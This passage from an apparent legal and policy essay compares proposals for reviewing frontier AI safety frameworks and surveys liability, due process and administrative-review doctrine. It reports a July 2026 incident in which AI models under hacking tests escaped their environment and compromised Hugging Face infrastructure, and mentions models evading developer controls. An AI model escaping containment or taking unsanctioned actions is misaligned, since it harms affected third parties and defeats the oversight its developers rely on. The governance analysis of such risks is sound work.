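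The bill is much less clear about what happens if the company does too little. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or missing a report. It does not list an inadequate framework as an offence or expressly require the company to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could be substantive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says frameworks must meet these requirements. But the section of the bill that requires companies to have a framework, and sets the penalty for violations, lists its own requirements and does not mention the Under Secretary's. A company could therefore argue that ignoring the Under Secretary's requirements was not a violation. This looks like a drafting gap that a committee could fix by adding one sentence.

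The government itself could intervene only if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model. If a verifier found a framework inadequate but there was no such risk, the main pressure on the company would be publicity, because it would have to publish a redacted copy of the report. FAI, a technology think tank, considers Commerce's limited role a strength because the bill relies on specialists with more capacity and expertise than the department. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

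Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government even less power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

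Independent evaluators would assess companies and their models, and would have to warn Commerce within 72 hours of finding such a risk. They would register with the department but would not need a licence. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Bullock also described the bill's rulemaking power as almost nonexistent, which means no agency could set a minimum standard for frameworks.

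Nathan Calvin, another critic in the same post, objected to the test for blocking a model. By his account, Commerce would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would give it no deference. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a restriction would do to the developer. Calvin thought this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

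The draft came out of an earlier Anthropic proposal that left more options open. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency might act when a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even if the harm was not imminent. Its proposed safeguards against abuse included "cabined discretion", under which the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. In that version, the agency could not act against a developer with a weak framework unless the developer's own staff or its evaluator concluded that the risk was significant.

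Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the aim was to let Commerce, backed by an evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Mowshowitz quoted his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. "Insufficient safeguards" is a substantive test, but in the draft it matters only once a catastrophe is close.

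The three proposals would let the government ask the following questions. Cimino said Anthropic's draft translates the June framework into legislative language, so the draft's entries on publication, coverage and adherence assume that it follows that framework.

| Question | ARI blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the required subjects? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
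| Did the developer follow it? | Yes, through government examiners | Yes, through a yearly outside audit | Mostly through the developer's own yearly certification |
| Do its reasons hold up? | Yes | Through licensed verifiers | Through registered evaluators |
| Is it good enough? | Yes, against federal minimum standards | Through licensed verifiers, with orders only for an imminent catastrophe | Only whether a model poses an imminent catastrophe, and a judge decides |

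Senators have discussed another design, a general duty of care. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send in government auditors. The duty resembles the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Trump suggested he saw no need for new rules, so any such bill is unlikely to pass.

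### Courts after harm

Courts already decide what counts as reasonable, and may soon do so for a frontier AI developer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began during OpenAI's internal test of its models' hacking abilities. The models escaped, reached the internet and compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It may not have told the AI Office first, as 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

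California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". This claim is about the quality of the safeguards, and the state could not bring it under SB 53 unless OpenAI had also broken its framework or misdescribed it.

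OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more investment in stopping misbehaviour quickly. The state will probably say that OpenAI should have had these precautions in July. OpenAI can reply that it learned it needed them from an unprecedented attack. California's rules of evidence also generally stop a plaintiff from using precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence.

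The state's case rests on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance in California is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety. A court decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing how serious the harm is against how useful the defendant's conduct is to society. Because the defendant's own policy does not set the test, a judge could find that testing hacking agents in a poorly contained environment was an unreasonable danger to the public even if OpenAI had fully followed its Preparedness Framework.

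Negligence law, which a company in Hugging Face's position could use, works similarly. The defendant must take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. In the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that sealing off a test environment costs $2 million, the chance of an escape without it is 1 in 100, and an escape would do $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a developer that skipped the precaution would be negligent. Juries rarely have such precise numbers, but they make the same kind of comparison.

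A developer cannot defend its framework by showing that its competitors did no better. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. Two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution.

Courts treat a company's internal safety rules in much the same way, as evidence of what care required. A plaintiff can use a broken rule to show that the company knew about a danger and had a way to reduce it, though breaking a rule does not prove negligence by itself. Like SB 53, this gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. But a company with a thin framework can't defend itself by proving that it complied, so it gains much less from writing one.

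The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" covers statements likely to mislead the public, so a framework that overstates a company's safeguards could itself be a violation. "Unlawful" lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, possibly including SB 53. The state's decision not to lead with SB 53 makes sense if it wants to attack OpenAI's safeguards directly. Under SB 53, it would have had to argue about the wording of OpenAI's framework and could have expected only a modest penalty.

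Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had filed a broader suit on 12 November. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier models, and that the companies know this. If they are right, no framework can be adequate at present, however well a company writes it or follows it. They cite the companies' own statements, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

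This second suit is harder to win. The Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs under the same law must show that they themselves lost money or property. A court would also have to decide what five or six of the world's largest AI developers must do differently, or whether they must stop, and judges may think legislators should decide that. The state's case is also difficult. The main victim of the July attack was one company, so the state has to show a danger to the public. Courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

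Courts can in principle ask all five review questions, and they can force a company to hand over internal records that SB 53 lets it keep. But they normally act on one incident, after it has happened, and a ruling may come years after the model is obsolete. For a risk that could kill thousands of people at once, a judgment afterwards is a poor substitute for a sound framework beforehand. The main value of litigation is deterrence, since a developer that expects a jury to examine its safeguards has a reason to improve them now.

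Congress could weaken that threat. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, but it would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include nuisance and negligence. Calvin read Anthropic's draft as going further by barring state courts from suspending an AI model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states keep a role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

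### Arguments against adequacy standards

Many people who accept that frameworks can be too weak still doubt that a government should decide which ones are. Their most basic objection is that nobody can measure adequacy well enough. In its June framework, Anthropic called the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline and acknowledged that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

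The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test shows how serious this problem is. In an invented example, a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One verifier might put the chance at 0.5% and another at 5%, and there is no record of past cases to show which is right. The developer would prefer to hire the first verifier, whose estimate is below the 2% threshold.

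Supporters of adequacy standards can answer that a regulator need not measure the total risk to recognise a bad framework. It can require minimum practices, such as letting a model make several attempts at a task, stating thresholds as test results, or explaining why a test is good enough. ARI's standards are mostly of this kind. Courts also judge reasonable care without precise probabilities. If adequacy is left to the developer, it has to make the same estimate with the same poor tools, and it benefits from a low one. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that sets an exact limit on risk, but weak against minimum standards that catch careless testing. Such standards do little, however, to distinguish a fairly good framework from a very good one.

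Opponents also worry that the government would set standards that soon become outdated and are slow to change. OpenAI could replace its outdated framework without asking anyone, but a federal agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. In the meantime, a company might spend its safety budget on meeting an obsolete test.

Both ARI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to deal with this by keeping test methods out of the statute. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements every year, and verifiers would choose their own methods and have to show how they would keep them current. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, praised the bill for setting one public standard without locking a testing method into law. ARI would have the regulator update its standards on a fixed schedule and would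 end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Both proposals handle testing well, but each has another part that could be hard to correct. Under ARI's blueprint, standards can never become less protective of the public. The regulator may relax a technical requirement that better science has made unnecessary, but only if someone proves that the public would be just as safe, which may be difficult when the rule was a mistake from the start. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the Act could eventually fail to cover dangerous models.

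The third worry is that an administration would use the power to punish companies it dislikes, a risk Anthropic recently faced. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned nineteen days later, after a private agreement. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the government disclosed no specific threat, and that the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

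Bullock acknowledged the concern even though he preferred the FRONTIER Act. He wrote that a hostile president could most easily abuse the powers of rulemaking and emergency shutdown, so it might make sense to limit them. A vague standard makes abuse easier, because an official who wants to hurt a company can always find someone to say that its benefits do not outweigh its risks.

But the Fable 5 shutdown happened without any adequacy standard. The government used a law written for other purposes, and outsiders could not check its decision against published criteria. A statute that specified the test, required written reasons and sent disputes to a court would have made the order harder to issue and easier to challenge. The Atlantic Council draws this conclusion and calls for legislation. ARI makes a similar case for its blueprint, under which an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours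 unless the government asked a court to extend it.

A new statute helps only if officials have to use it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, could argue that the limit did not apply and use export controls again.

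## Due process: fair procedure and arbitrary decisions

Even if an official follows every legal step in ordering an AI model shut down, the company may still call the order arbitrary. American courts have heard that complaint about other government decisions for more than a century. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Corporations count as persons under both clauses, so an AI developer can rely on them.

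Courts have drawn two guarantees from those words. Judges applying procedural due process ask how the government reached its decision. Judges applying substantive due process ask whether the government had an adequate justification, however carefully it decided. Judges have therefore tried both kinds of review, which roughly correspond to process review and substantive review of safety frameworks.

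### Two ways to be arbitrary

Procedural due process usually means notice, a chance to be heard and an impartial decision-maker. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the balancing test for how much process a case requires. Redish and McCall, in *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State*, describe the protection as conditional, because the government may still take someone's property once it has followed the required procedures.

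A correct decision can still violate due process. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a Florida law let a seller reclaim goods through a court clerk and a sheriff before any hearing. Firestone used it to take back a stove and stereo it had sold to Margarita Fuentes, who still owed about $200 on them. The Supreme Court struck the law down without deciding who should have the goods. Fuentes was entitled to a hearing before the seizure, even if Firestone might have won at that hearing.

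In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside. Florida had committed Kenneth Donaldson to a mental hospital in 1957 and kept him there for almost 15 years. A jury later found that he had not been dangerous. The Court said that even if the original commitment was proper, Florida could not keep holding him once the reasons for it had gone. The encyclopedia entry *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* cites the case after stating that a groundless decision may violate substantive due process "regardless of how it came to be made".

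The Court stated the general point most clearly in two cases that the injured people lost. *Deprived Without Due Process* describes one of them, *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which a prisoner sued after slipping on a pillow that a deputy had carelessly left on a jail stairway. The Court held that carelessness alone does not violate the Due Process Clause, but it also wrote that due process bars some government actions "regardless of the fairness of the procedures used to implement them".

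In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), Justice David Souter distinguished two kinds of arbitrariness, which *Daniels* had not quite done. He described protection against arbitrary government action as the core of due process, and wrote that the fault may lie in unfair procedure or in using power "without any reasonable justification in the service of a legitimate governmental objective". Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring, wrote that some actions "are prohibited no matter what procedures attend them".

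Under American constitutional law, an act can be arbitrary even if the government followed proper procedure. It is hard to decide how poor a justification must be before a court intervenes, and the Supreme Court has changed its answer several times.

### From Lochner to Lee Optical

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court closely reviewed the substance of a law that limited bakery workers to 10 hours a day and 60 a week. New York defended the limit as a health measure. By five votes to four, the Court decided that baking was not unhealthy enough to justify the limit and called such a law an "unreasonable, unnecessary and arbitrary" interference with the freedom to make contracts. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, cited evidence that flour dust damaged bakers' lungs and argued that when informed people disagreed, the legislature should decide. The majority had in effect reviewed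 the law for adequacy, although its members knew no more about lung disease than the legislators did.

For about three decades, courts used this reasoning to strike down laws on wages, prices and working hours. The Supreme Court abandoned this reasoning in the 1930s. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it upheld a minimum wage for women, and a year later, in *United States v. Carolene Products*, it said judges should presume that ordinary commercial laws have a rational basis.

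*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how easily a law can pass that test. An Oklahoma law barred opticians from putting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. A lower court found the requirement irrational because an optician could work out a lens's strength by measuring it. The Supreme Court agreed that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases but upheld it. The legislature might have thought that prescriptions were needed often enough to justify requiring one every time, or that the rule would encourage people to have their eyes examined. Nobody had to prove that the legislators had actually thought either.

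The Court went further in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case in which it applied the same test to an equal protection claim. It said that a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A judge applying this test doesn't examine the government's real reasons, so the test is weaker than the arbitrary-and-capricious review that courts apply to federal agencies, which have to defend the reasons they gave when they acted.

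Governments do occasionally lose in court. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Tennessee law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. The court could find no purpose for the law except protecting funeral directors from competition, and it did not consider that purpose legitimate. Two years later, in *Powers v. Harris*, another appeals court upheld a similar Oklahoma law, holding that a state may favour a local industry. A developer that accused a legislature of writing safety rules to favour the developer's rivals might therefore win in one part of the country and lose in another.

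### Rights with deep roots

When a law restricts a right that courts consider fundamental, they still require the government to have a compelling reason for the law and to tailor it narrowly to that reason. Most of the disagreement since the 1960s has been about which unwritten rights are fundamental.

In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the Court upheld Washington State's ban on assisted suicide. It asked whether the claimed right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", and required a careful description of that right, because almost any right looks traditional if described broadly enough. The Court relied less on this test when it recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, then returned to it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which considers how due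 process might apply to AI systems if they had rights, says *Dobbs* arguably weakened substantive rights.

*Dobbs* changes little for an AI developer. Courts had already been applying their weakest form of review to laws regulating business since the 1930s, and a company could hardly show that releasing a powerful model is a liberty deeply rooted in American history. A law that controlled the content of a model's output could face stricter review, but under the First Amendment rather than due process.

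### What shocks the conscience

These tests apply to legislation. A regulator can also injure a company through a decision about that company alone, and *Lewis* sets a different test for such decisions.

The case arose in 1990, when a Sacramento County deputy chased a motorcycle through a residential neighbourhood for 75 seconds, at up to 100 miles an hour and sometimes only 100 feet behind. The motorcycle tipped over, and the deputy's car hit and killed the passenger, 16-year-old Philip Lewis. The Supreme Court held that an official's act is arbitrary in the constitutional sense only if it shocks the conscience. The Court had coined that phrase in *Rochin v. California* (1952), after officers had a suspect's stomach pumped by force.

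Souter wrote that carelessness never violates the clause and that intentional, unjustifiable harm is the most likely to do so. Between these extremes, much depends on how long the official had to think. Prison staff who ignore an inmate's medical needs have time to reflect, so deliberate indifference is enough to make them liable. An officer in a sudden chase has only seconds, and is liable only for intending harm unrelated to the arrest. Smith had no such intent, so Lewis's parents lost. A regulator that spent months deciding whether to block a model would be closer to the prison staff than to Smith, and a court could reasonably hold it to a higher standard.

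The sheriff's department had a written pursuit policy that told officers to contact the dispatch centre, consider whether the offence justified the speed, and stop when the danger outweighed the benefit of an immediate arrest. The appeals court found that Smith had apparently disregarded the policy, and treated this as evidence of deliberate indifference to the boys' lives. The Supreme Court held that his conduct did not shock the conscience, whether or not it breached "law enforcement's own codes of sound practice". Breaking one's own safety policy therefore does not by itself make an act unconstitutionally arbitrary. Following the policy would not have protected Smith either if he had set out to injure someone.

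*Lewis* mentioned one standard with more content. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), which concerned a man with a severe intellectual disability in a state institution, the Court held that staff had to exercise professional judgment about his care. Judges were to presume that a qualified professional had decided properly, unless the decision departed so far from accepted practice that it could not have rested on professional judgment. A test like this could catch a safety decision that no competent evaluator would defend, without requiring the judge to choose a better one. But the test depends on a profession with accepted standards, and frontier AI is still developing those. The Court also tied the test to people who depend on the state for their care.

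Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring in *County of Sacramento v. Lewis*, objected to the "shocks the conscience" test because he distrusted the conscience of unelected judges. He preferred to ask what the nation had traditionally protected. Levinson (2010), in *Time to Bury the Shocks the Conscience Test*, objected that the test leaves too many people without a remedy. Levinson found that courts dismiss most complaints that landowners and government employees bring over arbitrary treatment, because the courts do not treat property or public employment as fundamental rights. An AI developer refused a licence would make much the same kind of claim as a landowner refused a building permit.

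### An invented licensing rule

In a hypothetical case, a state forbids the release of any AI model that solves at least 30 of 50 cyber tasks. The state agency tests two models. One solves 31 tasks, so the agency blocks it. The other, made by a rival, solves 29 and goes on sale. There is no evidence that a model solving 31 tasks is noticeably more dangerous than one solving 29.

If the agency gave the first developer no chance to dispute its score, the developer would have a good procedural claim. If it won, it would probably get a hearing, but the agency could then block the model again. The developer's substantive claim is much weaker. The legislature could have thought that models become more dangerous as they solve more of these tasks and that it had to draw the line somewhere, which is enough under *Lee Optical*. The state would also win if the line were at 10 tasks or 45. The state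 would probably lose only if the rule had nothing to do with danger, for example if it banned models whose names began with a vowel.

Due process gives the public almost no protection against rules that are too weak, though it gives developers some against rules that are too strict. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers left a four-year-old boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was beating him, and the father eventually caused him permanent brain damage. The Court held that due process does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. By the same reasoning, if a regulator approved a weak framework and a disaster followed, the victims would normally have no due process claim against the regulator.

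### Is substantive due process a contradiction?

Many lawyers think the courts should never have reviewed substance under this clause. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely gave the best-known version of the objection in 1980, arguing that "process" means procedure, so "substantive due process" is a contradiction in terms, like "green pastel redness". Lawrence Rosenthal made the same textual point in *Not So Fast, Mr. Sandefur* (2012), part of a debate in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound.

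A second objection is historical. Chapman and McConnell (2012), in *Due Process as Separation of Powers*, accept that early Americans applied due process to legislatures, but in only two ways. A legislature could not authorise officials or courts to take away someone's rights without proper procedure. It also could not take those rights away itself by passing an act that amounted to a judgment against particular people. For example, a legislature that took A's land and gave it to B was deciding a case, which only a court could do.

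Chapman and McConnell found only two courts before the Civil War that struck down a general, forward-looking law for denying people a liberty they ought to have had, and they call both exceptions controversial. On this view, a statute ordering one named developer to destroy its model might violate due process, but a foolish statute that applied equally to every developer would not.

Chapman and McConnell also describe a rival reading by Ryan Williams, who argues that the Fifth Amendment of 1791 did not originally contain a substantive guarantee, but that courts had developed one by the time the states ratified the Fourteenth in 1868. On his reading, judges could review the substance of state laws but not federal ones. If courts adopted this view, a developer could bring a substantive challenge to California's SB 53 but not to a federal law with the same wording.

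*In Defense of Substantive Due Process, or the Promise of Lawful Rule* (Sandefur, 2013) gives the fullest defence of the doctrine here. Sandefur points out that the clause promises due process *of law*, and argues that an arbitrary command is not law, even when the proper body issues it. The idea goes back to Magna Carta, in which the English king promised to act against free men only by the judgment of their equals or "the law of the land". The promise would have been worthless if whatever the king ordered counted as the law of the land, so some standard other than the ruler's say-so must separate lawful acts from unlawful ones. Sandefur finds that standard in five qualities that judges and philosophers have long associated with law: generality, regularity, fairness, rationality and service to a public purpose.

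His best argument is that procedure makes little sense without substance. Cato Unbound's *General and Specific Guarantees of Lawful Rule* (2012) summarizes his view as being that people are entitled to procedures "only because they are entitled to lawful treatment". A hearing is useful only if the person can say something that ought to change the result. If the official may decide for any reason or none, evidence has no bearing on the outcome and the hearing is a formality. A safety review would similarly be a formality if the reviewer could check only that a safety committee had met, and not whether its decision had any connection to the test results.

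The argument is weaker as a guide for judges. Gary Lawson set it out in steps in Cato Unbound's *Would Half a Loaf by Any Other Name Throw Out the Baby?* (2012). Officials need valid law before they can take someone's liberty or property, and an unconstitutional statute is not valid law, so a deprivation under such a statute lacks due process. But this reasoning requires a separate ground for finding the statute unconstitutional. Due process adds little if another clause provides that ground, and if irrationality alone is enough, judges have to decide how irrational a law must be, as they did in *Lochner*. Sandefur worked for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which often challenges economic regulation in court, and he would welcome stricter review of such regulation.

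*Why Chapman And McConnell Are Wrong About Substantive Due Process* (Cato Unbound, 2012) replies that Chapman and McConnell attacked a straw man, because substantive due process is not about judges inventing rights that no legislature can change. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. *No Arbitrary Power*, a later article by Randy Barnett and Evan Bernick, observes that even Chapman and McConnell's theory requires judges to look at what a law contains, if only to see whether it is general and forward-looking.

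These critics can accept that a fair procedure can produce a senseless decision. They object to judges using this clause to overturn the decisions of elected legislatures. That objection has little force if a legislature chooses to have safety frameworks reviewed for substance, because the reviewer's power would then come from a statute. But such a reviewer might still act as judges did in *Lochner*, when a vague standard of reasonableness let them substitute their own economic views for the legislature's.

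### Why a private framework cannot violate the clause

All of this law binds only government, a limit lawyers call the state action requirement. The Fourteenth Amendment, quoted in Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, provides that no "State" shall deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process, and the Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are private companies, so they cannot violate either clause by writing or following a safety framework, however arbitrary it might be.

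The exceptions are narrow. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Court held that a company that owned a whole town could not have a woman prosecuted for handing out religious leaflets on its pavement. The Court later refused to extend this to shopping centres. Under *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private body performing a public function counts as the government only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function. Governments have never been the only ones to develop software or test it for danger.

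Regulation does not turn a company into the government either. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company cut off a customer's power without a hearing. The state regulated the company heavily, and the company had filed a document with the state utility commission reserving its right to cut off customers who did not pay. The Court still treated the decision as private, because the commission had allowed the practice without ordering it. A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 and then decides for itself to release a model is in much the same position. The decision could count as government action if a regulator dictated it, but the complaint would then be about the regulator.

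Some writers want to apply the principle to AI companies anyway. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that developers set up internal courts to interpret the documents that describe how their models should behave. Users could flag a disputed response, outsiders could submit arguments, and a panel of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would publish reasoned rulings. The rulings would guide later decisions and help train new models. Darmon and Reed see a historical pattern in which societies extended courts, due process and basic rights to private powers such as the East India Company and company towns.

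Their proposal concerns model behaviour, but an internal court would also suit safety frameworks well. When the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed, no body could settle the matter by publishing its reading of the Preparedness Framework. An internal court could have done so, though OpenAI would have paid its judges. The legal history offers the proposal less support. *Marsh* protected free speech in one unusual kind of town, and later courts limited it to such towns. A company that set up an internal court would do so by choice, and could presumably abolish it.

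Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company, but leaves the question open for model constitutions. State legislatures have partly answered it for safety frameworks, because a statute such as SB 53 can bind a company to its own framework without treating the company as a government.

Due process applies more naturally to what the government does to developers. In 2026 the White House set up a federal review of frontier models by executive order. The Cato Institute complained in July that nobody knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle, but asks whether this one will work as a governance process or just leave decisions to officials'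 discretion, a difference it regards as largely procedural. A developer's lawyers would probably agree, because a company can challenge secret criteria for denying it notice and a fair chance to respond. The company would almost certainly lose if it claimed that the government had no rational ground for worrying about a model that can hack.

### California's fair procedure doctrine

The nearest private-law equivalent is a doctrine that California judges developed case by case, beginning with *James v. Marinship* (1944). In that case, a union controlled the jobs at a shipyard through an agreement with the employer and kept Black workers out of full membership. The California Supreme Court held that a union could not both monopolise the jobs and arbitrarily exclude people from membership. Over the following decades, the courts applied similar rules to professional societies and private hospitals.

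The clearest statement of the doctrine is in *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974). The society had rejected a dentist, Leon Pinsker, because he had a professional arrangement with another dentist who lacked the required orthodontic training. He did not need membership to practise, but exclusion could harm his career. The court held that when the law forbids a private association to act arbitrarily, its decision must be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair". These requirements resemble the two guarantees of due process, applied to a private body.

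The court was much stricter about procedure than about substance. It warned judges against substituting their own view for an association's on matters the association understood better, and it did not strike down the society's rule about unqualified colleagues. Pinsker won because the society applied a defensible rule unfairly, without giving him an adequate chance to answer the charge.

*Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2000) extended the doctrine to ordinary business. MetLife had dropped Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its list of preferred doctors. His contract let either side end the arrangement without cause, and MetLife later pointed to his history of malpractice claims. A divided court held that an insurer must use fair procedure if it is powerful enough that removal from its list would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area.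 Such an insurer could not contract out of the duty. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the same court extended the doctrine to private universities that discipline students for misconduct, and required notice and a meaningful chance to respond.

Several of the largest AI developers are headquartered in California, so the doctrine could plausibly reach them. The most likely claimant would be someone a developer had denied access. Suppose a company restricts its best cyber model to approved users, as its framework requires, and rejects a small security firm without explanation. The firm could argue that it cannot compete without the model. If a court accepted this, it could ask whether the company had explained the rejection and let the firm respond, and whether the rule for approving users was rational.

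The firm would first have to show that the developer had the kind of power MetLife was alleged to have. That would be difficult while several companies sell strong models and others publish theirs for anyone to download, but easier if only one model could do the work and the firm's customers expected the firm to use it. The developer could also point out that the courts have mostly applied the doctrine to bodies that control entry to a profession, a job or an education, and that a software supplier is normally free to choose its customers.

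Even a win for the security firm would not help someone who thought the framework was too weak. The doctrine protects people from arbitrary exclusion, and a member of the public who fears a cyberattack has not been excluded from anything. A court could tell the company to reconsider one customer's application, but it would have no reason to consider whether the company's threshold for dangerous cyber ability was sensible.

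## Reviewing the reasons without remaking the decision

Due process lets courts require a hearing for a company or strike down a rule that no rational legislature could have passed, but it leaves a wide gap between the two. For federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 fills much of that gap by requiring courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". A judge applying this test checks whether the evidence the agency had supports its explanation. If it does not, the agency has to decide again, and it may reach the same result with better reasons.

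The Act does not cover private companies, so nobody can use it to challenge a developer's badly reasoned safety framework. But a legislature could tell a regulator to review developers' decisions in the same way, and fifty years of court cases give a good idea of what that would involve.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The law let it act against additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food and old paint, and no study could cleanly separate the sources. The EPA relied on a patchwork of studies. In one, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and the lead in their blood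 almost doubled. Another traced lead through the body precisely but had results for only two people.

Manufacturers sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, weighed the science itself and threw the rule out. The full court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), and restored the rule by five votes to four. Two judges in the majority disagreed about what judges should do with this kind of evidence.

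Chief Judge David Bazelon thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". Judges on opposite sides could each make plausible but simplistic arguments about the data. He wanted courts to focus on the agency's procedures, so that scientists and the public could find the errors that judges would miss.

Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this came close to no substantive review at all. He argued that courts have let Congress give agencies broad powers because judges check that agencies use them lawfully and rationally. Judges can do that without becoming experts, as long as they have enough background to follow the argument, as they do in patent cases. They must still uphold a decision they would not have made themselves, unless it is irrational or discriminatory.

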